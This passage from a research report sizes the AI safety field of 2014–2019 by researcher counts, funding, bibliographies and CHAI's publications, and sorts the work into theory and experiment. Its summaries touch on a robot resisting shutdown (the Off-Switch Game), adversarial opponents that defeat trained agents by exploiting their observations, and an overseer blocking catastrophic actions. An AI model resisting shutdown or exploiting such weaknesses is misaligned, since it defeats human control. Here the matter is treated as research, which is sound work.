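| End of 2016 | 12–13 | FTE at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | AI Impacts and Farquhar's budget notes |
| End of 2016 | 22–23 | The same, plus half a person for each of 20 FLI projects | Calculation above |
| 2017 | under 100 | People in technical and strategy work | Wiblin |
| 2017 | about 30 | Technical researchers | Todd, looking back in 2022 |
| 2017 | 58–87 | Technical researchers | McAleese's growth rate, run backwards |
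| 2017 | about 35 | Technical FTE | Straight-line rule on the 2025 list |
| Late 2018 onwards | 37 | Full-time researchers who posted on the Alignment Forum | *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* |
| 2019 | about 110 | Researchers with work in Larks's review | *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* |
| 2019 | just under 50 | Technical researchers | Todd's figures, with steady growth |
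| 2019 | about 57 | Technical FTE | Straight-line rule on the 2025 list |
| 2020 | about 50 | Full-time technical researchers | Vox |

The estimates disagree mostly because they use different definitions. Those that count technical researchers by time worked mostly fit a field of 25 to 35 people in 2017 and 40 to 60 in 2019. None of these divides the researchers between theory and experiment, so that split has to be worked out team by team.

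### The DeepMind and OpenAI teams

Papers name their contributors, so they are a better guide to the size of a company's team than a guess at its payroll. "AI Safety Gridworlds", from November 2017, has eight authors: Jan Leike, Miljan Martic, Victoria Krakovna, Pedro Ortega, Tom Everitt, Andrew Lefrancq, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg. Rice lists all eight under DeepMind. Legg, a co-founder of the company, had other work, and Everitt is also listed under the Australian National University. The team at the end of 2017 was therefore probably six or seven FTE, about twice its size a year earlier.

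Author lists can also make a team look bigger than it was. DeepMind's 2018 paper on reward modelling, a method for training systems from people's judgments, adds David Krueger and Vishal Maini. Rice lists Krueger at FHI and CHAI but not at DeepMind, so he was probably a visitor or an outside collaborator.

OpenAI's team grew later. Its two authors on the 2017 paper about human preferences were Christiano and Amodei, the same pair as in Farquhar's note. Geoffrey Irving joined them on "AI Safety via Debate" in 2018. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" had eight OpenAI authors in September 2019, and a paper on safe exploration that November added Alex Ray and Joshua Achiam. With Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability, that makes 11 people. Several also worked on other things, including Alec Radford, who is better known for building the language models, so a range of 6 to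 11 FTE seems reasonable.

The straight-line rule gives OpenAI only 5 researchers in 2019 because it doesn't allow for a team shrinking, and Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 to start Anthropic. AI Watch has the opposite weakness to the author lists, because it misses some researchers. It has no OpenAI entry for Nisan Stiennon, the second author of the fine-tuning paper.

Some of these people came from the organisations that had done most of the earlier work. According to AI Impacts, several key researchers moved from MIRI, FLI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. Leike and Krakovna fit this description best. Rice also lists Leike under MIRI and FHI, and Krakovna under FLI and MIRI, and both were probably among DeepMind's new hires that year. Orseau and Everitt came from universities and research institutes, and Christiano from Berkeley. Amodei and Olah moved to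 OpenAI from Google Brain, so they enlarged OpenAI's team without adding to the industry total.

Being listed under several organisations doesn't prove that a researcher moved from one to another. Ryan Carey appears under MIRI, FHI, OpenAI and two others, but the organisations are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't show when he joined each one. Some of the MIRI and FHI listings may also be for unpaid or part-time roles.

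Christiano's move to OpenAI shifted one researcher from theory to experiment. His FLI project at Berkeley was theoretical, but at OpenAI he became first author of one of the field's best-known experimental papers.

### What one job change does to the money

Suppose that a researcher runs safety experiments at a non-profit, at a cost of $100,000 a year, and moves to a company to do the same experiments for $300,000. By Farquhar's figures, spending on experiments in 2016 was $1.65 million. If that had included this researcher at the lower cost, the move would raise it to

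$1.65m − $0.10m + $0.30m = $1.85m

Theory's figure that year was $1.84 million. Experiment goes from clearly behind to just ahead, although the same people are doing the same work.

If a researcher switched from theory to experiment during the move, theory's total would fall to $1.74 million and experiment's would rise to $1.95 million. One person would also move from the theory headcount to the experiment headcount. If the non-profit then used the $100,000 to hire another theorist, theory's total and headcount would return to their original levels, and the field would have one more researcher.

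When a researcher moves from theory to experiment, the change in spending depends as much on the cost of the theory post as on the cost of the experimental one. If the theory post costs $30,000, as AI Impacts' tenfold gap implies, the move adds $270,000. If it costs $250,000, as a research fellow did at MIRI, the move adds only $50,000. This is why using researcher counts to estimate the division of money caused only a modest distortion in 2016. MIRI had 57% of the researchers at the four organisations, while theory had 53% of the money that Farquhar's tags assign to theory or experiment.

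### When experimenters came to outnumber theorists

The next table covers MIRI and the three companies. It counts MIRI's researchers as theorists, including those on the 2016 machine learning agenda, and also counts Orseau at DeepMind as a theorist.

| | Theoretical | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 8 | 4–5 |
| End of 2017 | about 10 | 7–10 |
| End of 2019 | 9–17 | 11–19 |

For 2017, the count of MIRI fellows rises from seven to nine, because two left and four joined. The count for the empirical side is five or six people at DeepMind, one and a half to three at OpenAI, and up to one at Google Brain.

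MIRI's figure for 2019 is the least reliable in the table. MIRI spent about $3.2 million on pay that year. At an assumed average of $150,000, that is about 21 people, or 16 without the five operations staff it named in 2018. The top of the range is all 16 counted as theorists. The bottom is eight, assuming that the other half worked on the undisclosed projects and leaving them unclassified. With 16 researchers, MIRI's total spending would be about $380,000 per researcher, so it is no longer safe to assume by 2019 that a company researcher cost more.

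On these figures, empirical researchers probably began to outnumber theoretical ones during 2018. This could plausibly have happened as early as late 2017 if the company teams were at the top of their ranges, or after 2019 if MIRI's undisclosed work was theoretical and the company teams were small. Counting students makes the later date less likely. If the 15 Open Philanthropy fellows spent half their time on safety experiments, they add 7.5 FTE to the empirical side, which puts it ahead at the end of 2019 even with the lowest company figures.

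Farquhar's forecast puts spending on experiment above spending on theory in 2017, so the shift to experiment comes about a year earlier when measured by spending than by number of researchers.

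## Counting papers from annual reviews, newsletters and bibliographies

Based on headcounts, experimenters seem to have begun to outnumber theorists around 2018. Counting papers is a way to check this without guessing who worked where, but finding them all is hard. Several people compiled lists of AI safety research during these years or soon afterwards, but each list had a different purpose and so left out different work.

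### The lists and what they miss

The best starting point is Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a December 2020 bibliography of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They tried to find everything that 17 organisations with some focus on safety had produced since 2016 in a conventional format, such as a journal article, conference paper, preprint, book or white paper, and found about 360 items. The database also contains about 570 items that are older, come from other organisations or appeared only on the web, but its coverage of these is patchy.

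Riedel and Deibel sort papers into technical and "meta" safety, roughly the distinction between technical and strategy research. They don't separate theory from experiment, so papers on logical uncertainty and papers on robustness both count as technical. Anyone counting theory and experiment separately still has to check each technical paper.

Every December from 2016, Larks published a review comparing each organisation's output with its budget to decide where to donate. The reviews therefore concentrate on groups that wanted donations rather than company teams, which did not need them. Larks also gave less credit to research that machine learning researchers would probably have done anyway. This favours MIRI, since hardly anyone else worked on its problems.

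FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the 2017 review, so nearly all its papers from that year are missing. One exception is "Trial without Error", which Larks mentioned in passing. It describes an experiment in which a trained overseer tries to stop a learning system from taking catastrophic actions. In 2018 Larks added several groups and read more widely, so some of the growth in experiments from one review to the next may be due to better coverage.

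Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018. It summarises new papers and posts, and Shah kept all the entries in a public spreadsheet, sorted by topic. The spreadsheet has no entries from before 2018, and it underrepresents theory because Shah often skipped good agent foundations work that he found hard to understand. Shah wrote the newsletter alone at first and had two other writers a year later. By September 2019 there were eight active summarisers, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). A rise in entries during 2019 could therefore mean only that more people were writing summaries.

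Shah also wrote a review of the field's work in 2018–19, which has the opposite bias to the newsletter. It favours conceptual insight and barely covers interpretability and adversarial examples, two of the most experimental topics. Counting papers from the review alone would make the field look much more theoretical than counting from the newsletter alone.

Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, used software to group alignment texts from several sources into five clusters. They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing in parallel. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly in preprints. They count governance as theoretical, so their clusters can't be used directly to divide research between theory and experiment.

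| Source | Years it helps with | Main gap | Likely effect on theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larks's reviews | 2016–2019 | Company teams, and FHI in 2017 | Too high |
| Alignment Newsletter | 2018–2019 | Agent foundations | Too low |
| Shah's 2018–19 review | 2018–2019 | Interpretability and adversarial examples | Too high |
| Riedel and Deibel | 2016–2019 | Forum posts and academics outside the 17 organisations | Unclear |
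| Kirchner and colleagues | All, unevenly | No separate class for strategy | Too high |

The forum posts missing from Riedel and Deibel's bibliography are mostly theoretical, while the missing academic papers include a lot of experimental work on robustness. These gaps skew the count in opposite directions, so their net effect is unclear.

### Merging the lists

The steps for turning these lists into a count are simple, though the second takes most of the time.

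1. Copy every entry into one table with its title, authors, organisations, format and the date when it first appeared.
2. Remove duplicates by comparing authors and abstracts as well as titles.
3. Remove work outside the narrow boundary, and move strategy research to its own table.
4. Have two people code the rest as theoretical, empirical or mixed.
5. Count by year and organisation, with forum posts in a separate column.

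The second step can't rely on titles alone because researchers change them. Andrew Critch's 2017 paper on an AI that serves people with different beliefs is called "Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning" in one place and "Servant of Many Masters" in another. Work can also be published in instalments. "Risks from Learned Optimization" came out in 2019 both as a paper and as a sequence of five forum posts, so a careless merge would count one piece of theory six times.

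The third step requires judgement even where someone has already sorted the papers. *TAI safety research*, a small set of labelled records that appears to come from Riedel and Deibel's database, includes "How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?" as safety research, though the paper's abstract is about black holes and the collapse of the vacuum. The set also includes "Confronting future catastrophic threats to humanity", which belongs with strategy. "Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice" is easier to classify as technical and empirical, because it tests a way for a human teacher to override a learning system before the system does something undesirable.

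The count also needs a rule for dating papers. Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by its first appearance, but change the date if a journal or conference later publishes it. "Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability", a mainly experimental DeepMind paper, first appeared in June 2018 but is dated 2019 in the labelled set. The philosophy paper "Cheating Death in Damascus" was available by 2017 but is dated 2020 in the database. Moving papers to later years makes the field seem to grow faster than it did. If theory papers wait longer for publication, which seems likely for those that go to philosophy journals, it also makes the early years look less theoretical. Dating every paper by first appearance avoids both problems but requires looking up each one by hand.

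#### Estimating what all the lists missed

The overlap between two lists can give a rough estimate of how many papers are missing from both. Suppose that list A has 60 papers for a year, list B has 50, and 40 are on both (invented numbers). List A then contains 80% of B's papers. If it also contains 80% of all the papers from that year, the total is 60 / 0.8 = 75. The two lists together contain 70, so five papers are missing from both.

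This works only if the compilers searched independently, and here they didn't. Riedel and Deibel used Larks's reviews and Shah's spreadsheet as sources, and Kirchner and colleagues built on the database and on Larks's reviews. Suppose that list A's compilers had copied ten of the 40 shared papers from list B. Their own search then found 50 papers, including 30 of B's 50, or 60%. The estimated total rises to 50 / 0.6, or about 83, and the estimated number of missing papers rises from five to 13. Agreement between the existing lists is therefore weak evidence that they are complete. A better test would be to search separately, for example through individual researchers' publication pages, and see how many of the results are new.

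### MIRI's papers in 2016 and 2017

MIRI's output shows how much these rules matter. Larks discussed nine technical papers under MIRI in 2016 and six in 2017.

| Paper | Review | Main evidence | Problem for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents | 2016 | Proof | – |
| Inductive Coherence | 2016 | Proof | – |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | 2016 | Proof | MIRI considered it superseded by the next paper |
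| Logical Induction | 2016 | Proof | – |
| A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem | 2016 | Proof | Lead author worked elsewhere |
| Self-Modification in Rational Agents | 2016 | Proof | Came out of a workshop that MIRI sponsored |
| Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals | 2016 | Formal model | – |
| Defining Human Values for Value Learners | 2016 | Argument | – |
| Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems | 2016 | Argument | – |
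| Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning | 2017 | Proof | Has two titles |
| Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators | 2017 | Proof | Appeared in December 2016 |
| Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework | 2017 | Formal model | – |
| A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience | 2017 | Proof | Shorter account of "Logical Induction" |
| Functional Decision Theory | 2017 | Argument | – |
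| Cheating Death in Damascus | 2017 | Argument | Dated 2020 in the database |

All 15 papers are theoretical. They include "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", the only one of the nine from 2016 that sets out MIRI's machine learning agenda, and "Defining Human Values for Value Learners", by Kaj Sotala. Sotala's FLI project counts as empirical, so the same researcher's grants and papers can be coded differently.

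The number of papers is much less certain than their type. As Larks grouped them, MIRI's output fell by a third, from nine papers to six. Larks's review years run from December to November, and moving "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators" to the year it appeared changes the counts to ten and five. Treating the shorter account of "Logical Induction" as a duplicate then lowers the second count to four. Using Riedel and Deibel's date for "Cheating Death in Damascus" lowers it to three, making the fall from ten 70%.

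Those choices also change the apparent cost per paper. Dividing MIRI's expenses by Larks's counts gives about $196,000 per paper in 2016 and $354,000 in 2017. Using the counts of ten papers for 2016 and three for 2017 gives $176,000 and $708,000. MIRI began withholding results in early 2017, so neither figure for that year is a good measure of what its research cost.

The institute also told Larks that some of its main achievements of 2017 were posts on its own research forum. One group of posts stated and solved a problem about game-playing agents that can form stable models of each other. Larks regarded the posts as work in progress and waited for finished papers, but noted that anyone who counted the posts might think MIRI's research had sped up.

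Dividing credit among organisations is also difficult. Armstrong was affiliated with both FHI and MIRI, and Larks credited his papers to FHI. Riedel and Deibel instead divide a paper equally among all the safety organisations associated with it, including those that only funded it. "Safely Interruptible Agents" would then count as half a paper each for DeepMind and FHI, or a third each if MIRI is included. The field's total stays the same, but anyone who codes papers by organisation as a shortcut, with MIRI as theory and DeepMind as experiment, would split this theory paper between the two categories.

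### What the 2019 figures allow

Riedel and Deibel give exact technical counts for only two years:

| Technical work counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the 17 safety organisations | 73 | 50 | –32% |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | –11% |
| With web content included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

The year 2020 is outside the period, but it shows how easily a choice of format can reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel could not explain that year's fall in papers and advised against drawing strong conclusions from it. The fall could reflect the pandemic, a move to blogging or papers they hadn't yet found.

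The 2019 count of 92 papers is roughly plausible, since it comes to between 1.5 and 2.3 papers for each of the 40 to 60 full-time technical researchers. It is far smaller than the 4,000 or so articles published each year in the broad field.

Riedel and Deibel give the counts for 2016 to 2018 only as a chart, so getting exact figures requires filtering their spreadsheet. They name CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical safety papers. MIRI isn't among them, although at the end of 2016 it had more safety researchers than the three company teams combined. Agent foundations made up a smaller share of conventional papers than its funding or staff would suggest, partly because some of the work was kept secret or posted on forums. Experiments didn't necessarily make up the rest, since FHI and CHAI both published theory.

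### Choices that change theory's share

Nobody has published a split of the 92 papers from 2019 into theory and experiment. To illustrate the size of the changes, the next table uses invented numbers, with 31 papers (about a third) counted as theoretical and 61 as empirical.

| Treatment of the 2019 papers | Theory | Total | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers only | 31 | 92 | 34% |
| Add 33 web items, all theoretical | 64 | 125 | 51% |
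| The same, with each web item worth a fifth of a paper | 37.6 | 98.6 | 38% |
| Add 125 web items, all theoretical | 156 | 217 | 72% |
| Remove 30 experiments that would have happened anyway | 31 | 62 | 50% |
| Add 30 robustness papers by outside academics | 31 | 122 | 25% |

The table uses two counts of web items, 33 and 125, because Riedel and Deibel's wording is ambiguous. Their figure of 125 most naturally means papers and web items together, which leaves 33 web items, but it could mean web items alone. In all three rows that include web items, theory's share is an upper limit, since some web items describe experiments.

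#### Forum posts

Forum posts make the biggest difference in this table, and the data on them are the worst. Of Riedel and Deibel's 358 web items, 106 came from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong (a related discussion site) and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum, or 45% in total. Riedel and Deibel included a post only if it seemed notable, and described the process as "pretty random", so their web items can't be treated as a representative sample.

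Excluding all posts would make the field look too experimental, because a theorist can finish an argument in a post, while someone with experimental results usually has a reason to write a conference paper. Posts had also become a normal way to publish. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. The share was probably lower in 2014–2019, since the forum only opened in 2018, but leaving out posts would still remove most of what MIRI made public that year.

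Including every post would be just as misleading, because many only comment on someone else's idea and others repeat old material. "Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification", for instance, appears in the labelled records as a 2018 post, but Jacob Steinhardt had already published it elsewhere. A workable rule is to include posts that state a new result or argument that a later paper could cite, combine posts that develop one idea, and drop posts that later became papers. The count should still appear with and without posts, because coders will disagree about what is new.

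#### Short papers and long ones

"Logical Induction" is more than 100 pages long and a workshop note may be only four, but each counts as one paper. Counting pages instead would also distort the comparison, because mathematicians include long proofs and experimenters can put months of engineering into one graph.

A better weight is the time researchers spent on each paper. If nobody recorded it, the coder can divide each author's year equally among the papers that author wrote. Suppose three theorists spend a year on one joint paper, while one experimenter writes three papers alone in the same year. Theory's share is 25% by number of papers, since it has one of the four. By time, the theory paper counts as three researcher-years and each experimental paper as a third of one, so theory's share is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

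The correction doesn't always favour theory. DeepMind's "AI Safety Gridworlds" has eight authors, while a conceptual post usually has one or two. The method also assumes that everyone worked on safety full time and published their work, but some company co-authors had other duties, and MIRI didn't publish all its work after 2017. The method is most useful for checking whether a difference in the number of papers comes from a difference in effort.

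#### Robustness research

The last two rows of the table come from a disagreement over which papers the database should include. In the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a reader who was evidently Steinhardt pointed out that it included AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, but not a paper on common image corruptions. Dan Hendrycks was first author of both papers, which came out in the same year. Only AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, but the other paper had about four times as many citations. He thought that this choice favoured safety organisations over junior doctoral students elsewhere.

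Riedel replied that the Hendrycks papers were borderline in any case, because someone would probably have written them even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. By that test, he would also drop most of DeepMind's robustness papers. Steinhardt thought the test was too strict. He argued that similar papers might well have appeared within three years, but that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail the test too.

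Riedel's test is stricter than the narrow boundary, which requires only a stated aim. It also removes more experiments than theory, because thousands of people might have run a given experiment on image classifiers, while very few might have proved a theorem about logical uncertainty. Using the test therefore makes the field look more theoretical. Stated aims are the fairer criterion for checking the critics' complaint.

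Riedel admitted that he and Deibel weren't experts and couldn't tell from an abstract which robustness papers were important. They relied on lists from organisations and references in review articles because wider searches found too few new papers for the time they took. Adding the missing academics would therefore require a coder who knows the robustness literature and checks each paper for a stated aim.

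### The years before the reviews

None of these lists covers 2014 and 2015 well. Larks began with 2016, apart from a few papers from December 2015, and Riedel and Deibel excluded earlier work because many organisations had incomplete records. More recent databases don't necessarily help. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes one made using a language model, but it starts after the period ends.

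One way to count papers is to use the reference lists of later literature reviews. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) covers the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. It lists the problems researchers had identified and surveys recent attempts to solve them. It cites a paper from 2014 only if that paper still seemed relevant four years later, so failed lines of research will tend to be missing. Hutter is known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, so he and his co-authors probably know that literature especially well. The review's subject and its authors' backgrounds probably both raise theory's share of the count.

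Steinhardt's 2015 essay on long-term and short-term safety problems and the 2015 research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark are useful for balance. Both are closer to mainstream AI and were written before anyone knew which ideas would last.

The other option is to use MIRI's publication list, which includes technical reports that never went through a journal or conference. One from 2015, "Vingean Reflection", is about how a system can reason reliably about successors smarter than itself. For 2014 this list should cover most of the narrow field, because MIRI was the only organisation with a technical budget in Farquhar's figures. It covers the field less well for 2015, when DeepMind already had a safety researcher and FLI's first grantees were starting work.

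With so few papers, finding one or two more could change a year's percentages a lot. It is safer to combine 2014 and 2015 and give the number of papers of each type, along with the list, so that anyone who knows of a missing experimental paper can add it.

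## Sorting the output of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

CHAI was among the largest sources of technical papers in Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, and its papers are unusually hard to sort into theory and experiment. Many define a mathematical problem, prove something about it and then try out a solution in simulation. At CHAI's launch in 2016, Stuart Russell said that "we need cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions", according to TerraSwarm (2016), the blog of a research centre that also funded one of CHAI's professors. Yet most of the technical papers from CHAI's Berkeley group by 2019 seem to rest on experiments.

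### Founding, money and growth

Russell launched CHAI in August 2016 with seven other professors, three at Berkeley, two at Cornell and two at Michigan. They worked on robotics, machine learning, psychology, logic and game theory. Open Philanthropy's five-year grant of $5.56 million made the launch possible. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. But Open Philanthropy understood that he had already allocated most of this money or soon would. It chose not to wait for the result of his application to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years.

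Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a further $200,000 over two years, awarded in November 2019 for research by graduate students and postdocs. The earlier table of Open Philanthropy's grants omits this award, which would add only 0.2% to the known total. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with almost $12 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual value of the first grant.

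In *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, Russell (2020) told supporters that by September 2020 CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and 5 staff. He gave no totals for earlier years, but CHAI started with eight professors, so nearly all the growth must have been in students, affiliates and staff. Attendance at CHAI's annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018 and 90 in 2019.

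About 25 of the researchers were doctoral students, a large number for a field with perhaps 40 to 60 full-time technical researchers in 2019.

### What is on the publication list

Russell's progress report ends with a list of publications, 145 of them dated 2016 to 2019. The annual number rises from 13 to 67. Several of the 2016 papers appeared at conferences in June and July, before CHAI existed.

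The list does not show who paid for each paper, but Open Philanthropy's launch grant can't have paid for most of them. Spread evenly over its term, the grant provided $1.11 million in 2019, or about $16,600 for each of that year's 67 papers. MIRI spent more than ten times as much per paper in 2016. CHAI's professors had other grants, and many of the publications are collaborations with other groups, according to CHAI's *Research* page.

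Location is the best available proxy for funding. Russell left the Cornell and Michigan groups out of his selection of CHAI's main results, so the count below also gives totals that exclude every paper by the four founding professors at those two universities. This removes 38 papers, 26 of them by the Cornell computer scientist Joseph Halpern, and leaves 107. The correction is imperfect, because some of the 107 probably had no CHAI money and some of the 38 may have had a little.

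Another 22 of the remaining papers are about human psychology. For example, Tom Griffiths and his colleagues studied why people's estimates stay too close to the first number they think of. Most of these papers use data about people, so they don't belong in a count of experiments on AI systems. Seven more are books for general readers or work on policy and ethics, and all seven go under strategy.

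The next table shows the 107 papers by year. The classification is preliminary and based mainly on titles and outlets, with a closer look at the best-known papers. A second coder would certainly classify some papers differently.

| | Full list | Without Cornell and Michigan | Theoretical | Empirical | Mixed | Strategy and ethics | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
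| 2017 | 22 | 16 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2018 | 43 | 32 | 3 | 19 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2019 | 67 | 51 | 7 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | **145** | **107** | **13** | **48** | **17** | **7** | **22** |

Of the 107 papers, 12% are theoretical, 45% empirical, 16% mixed, 7% strategy and ethics, and 21% psychology. Excluding the last two categories leaves 78 technical papers. Many of the empirical papers are about robots that work near people, such as a robot arm that learns from being pushed or a car that anticipates other drivers.

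A third way to draw the boundary is to use only the papers that Russell picked out as CHAI's main technical results. There are 18 from these years, counting "Adversarial Policies", which appeared in 2019 although he dated it 2020. Here are the shares for all three sets (rounding takes some rows slightly off 100%):

| Technical papers, 2016–2019 | Number | Theoretical | Empirical | Mixed | Theory's share if all mixed papers count as theory |
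|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 116 | 35% | 47% | 17% | 53% |
| Without Cornell and Michigan | 78 | 17% | 62% | 22% | 38% |
| Russell's selection | 18 | 28% | 39% | 33% | 61% |

Including Cornell and Michigan doubles theory's share, almost entirely because of Halpern, whose papers on causality and game theory are nearly all theoretical. Excluding these papers is debatable, since CHAI lists the foundations of rational agency and causality among its areas of greatest focus. But many of them have no obvious link to risks from advanced AI, and anyone applying the narrow boundary would have to check each one for a stated aim.

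Russell's selection is closest to the narrow boundary, and the mixed class matters most there. Only five of the 18 papers are purely theoretical, and six are mixed. Theory would have a clear majority if the mixed papers were counted as theory, but little more than a quarter if they were counted as experiment.

Riedel and Deibel must have left out most of CHAI's list. For 2019, they counted 73 technical papers from all 17 safety organisations together, only six more than CHAI alone listed. Riedel thought their choices were most likely to be inconsistent for CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, because all three also did a lot of research with little connection to advanced AI. When he noticed an inconsistency, he preferred to drop the doubtful papers rather than add similar ones.

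#### Duplicates and dates

Three papers on CHAI's list also appear among the 15 that Larks discussed under MIRI. One is Andrew Critch's proof that two programs with limited computing power can cooperate if each can read the other's code. Critch developed it at MIRI and took it through peer review at CHAI. Larks counted it in 2016, but CHAI dates it 2019. The other two are "Servant of Many Masters" and a paper on agents that modify their own goals. All three are theoretical, so adding the two lists would count them twice and make the field look more theoretical than it was.

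Russell's report also gives two dates for some papers. "Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment" is dated 2019 in his selection and 2017 in the full list. A paper on auctions by the Michigan economist and computer scientist Michael Wellman is dated 2012, four years before CHAI opened, so it is not counted. These errors hardly affect the totals, but they could change the apparent trend in a small class such as theory, which has only one paper in 2017.

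### Five papers

#### Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2016)

Inverse reinforcement learning works out what someone wants from what they do. The usual method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan instead described a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Their paper delivered the "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of the usual method that Russell had proposed in his application to the Future of Life Institute.

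The paper proves that the two players can find their best joint strategy by solving a simpler problem, in which a single decision-maker has incomplete information. It also proves that acting as if alone may not be the human's best strategy, because teaching the other player can lead to a better result.

In one of its examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a human acting alone would make two paperclips, and the robot would conclude that it should make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot can infer that the human hardly minds which it gets and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. Making one of each is better whenever θ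 is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

The paper also reports an experiment in a simple grid, where a simulated robot learned more from a simulated human who was trying to teach it than from one who just collected rewards. The proofs do not depend on this experiment, so the paper is theoretical.

#### The Off-Switch Game (2017)

The same four researchers then asked when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. The action is worth U to the human, and only the human knows the value of U.

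Acting immediately is worth the average of U, the action's value to the human, and switching off is worth zero. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either alternative. As an invented example, suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −6. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 5.

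The advantage of waiting shrinks when people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 5 − 8p, so the robot does better acting without asking when p is above 3/8. Waiting also has an advantage only if the robot is unsure about U. Russell acknowledged that a robot that starts with the wrong assumptions could become certain that it knows what people want, and then resist being switched off.

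This paper is theoretical because its conclusions follow from the model, and its authors trained no system to test them. It appeared at a 2017 conference, but Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the first version to 24 November 2016. Moving it to 2016 would give that year three theoretical papers and leave 2017 with none.

#### Inverse Reward Design (2017)

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind and forget about others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the goal itself. If w is the true reward, w̃ the one the designer wrote and M the environment the designer had in mind, then by Bayes' rule:

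P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w)

The term P(w̃ | w, M) is higher for written rewards that lead to good behaviour in M, as judged by the true reward.

Suppose the designer pictured a landscape of grass and paths, with no lava. The written reward then gives the robot no information about lava. If the robot started out treating −10, 0 and +10 as equally likely values for a square of lava, it still does. Now it finds a shortcut across two squares of lava that would save it 4 points. A robot that takes the written reward literally gives lava a value of zero and crosses. A robot that averages the three possible values also gets zero and crosses. A robot that considers the worst case calculates a net loss of 16 points and goes round. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't protect the robot here, and it has to be cautious as well.

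The experiments used small simulated landscapes of this kind. The cautious robots avoided lava much more often than those that took the reward literally. Carroll (2018) noted in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* that the method needed a lot of computation and was still limited to simple grid worlds.

The paper mixes theory and experiment. Its formal model explains why a robot should be cautious, but the exact calculation is too hard in practice, and only the experiments show that an approximate version behaves as intended.

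#### On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination (2019)

In a game with a winner and a loser, a program can safely assume that its opponent plays perfectly, because the opponent's mistakes only make winning easier. Assuming that a partner plays perfectly isn't safe, because the program may wait for help that the partner doesn't give.

Micah Carroll, who wrote the 2018 survey, and his colleagues tested this with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They trained some agents to play with copies of themselves or with other trained agents, and others to play with a model of human play built from recordings of people playing together. They then paired the agents with 60 people in five different kitchens.

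Agents trained only with other agents did extremely well with each other and much worse with people. Agents trained with the human model were better partners for people overall, though not in every kitchen. The argument about partners gives a reason to expect this, but measuring how much an agent loses in practice took an experiment, so the paper is empirical.

#### Adversarial Policies (2019)

Adam Gleave and colleagues studied simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained to wrestle, take penalties and run past a blocker. Gleave's team trained new opponents to beat these robots, which received no further training. The opponents won reliably after less than 3% as much training as their victims had received.

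The opponents won without playing well. In the blocking game, the opponent fell to the ground and lay in a strange position, and the victim stumbled as it tried to run past. The victim did much better against these attacks when the researchers stopped it from seeing its opponent. The attack seems to work by giving the victim's network observations that it handles badly, much as altered images fool classifiers. The paper is empirical, since nobody could have established this result by argument.

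### Idealized agents with and without experiments

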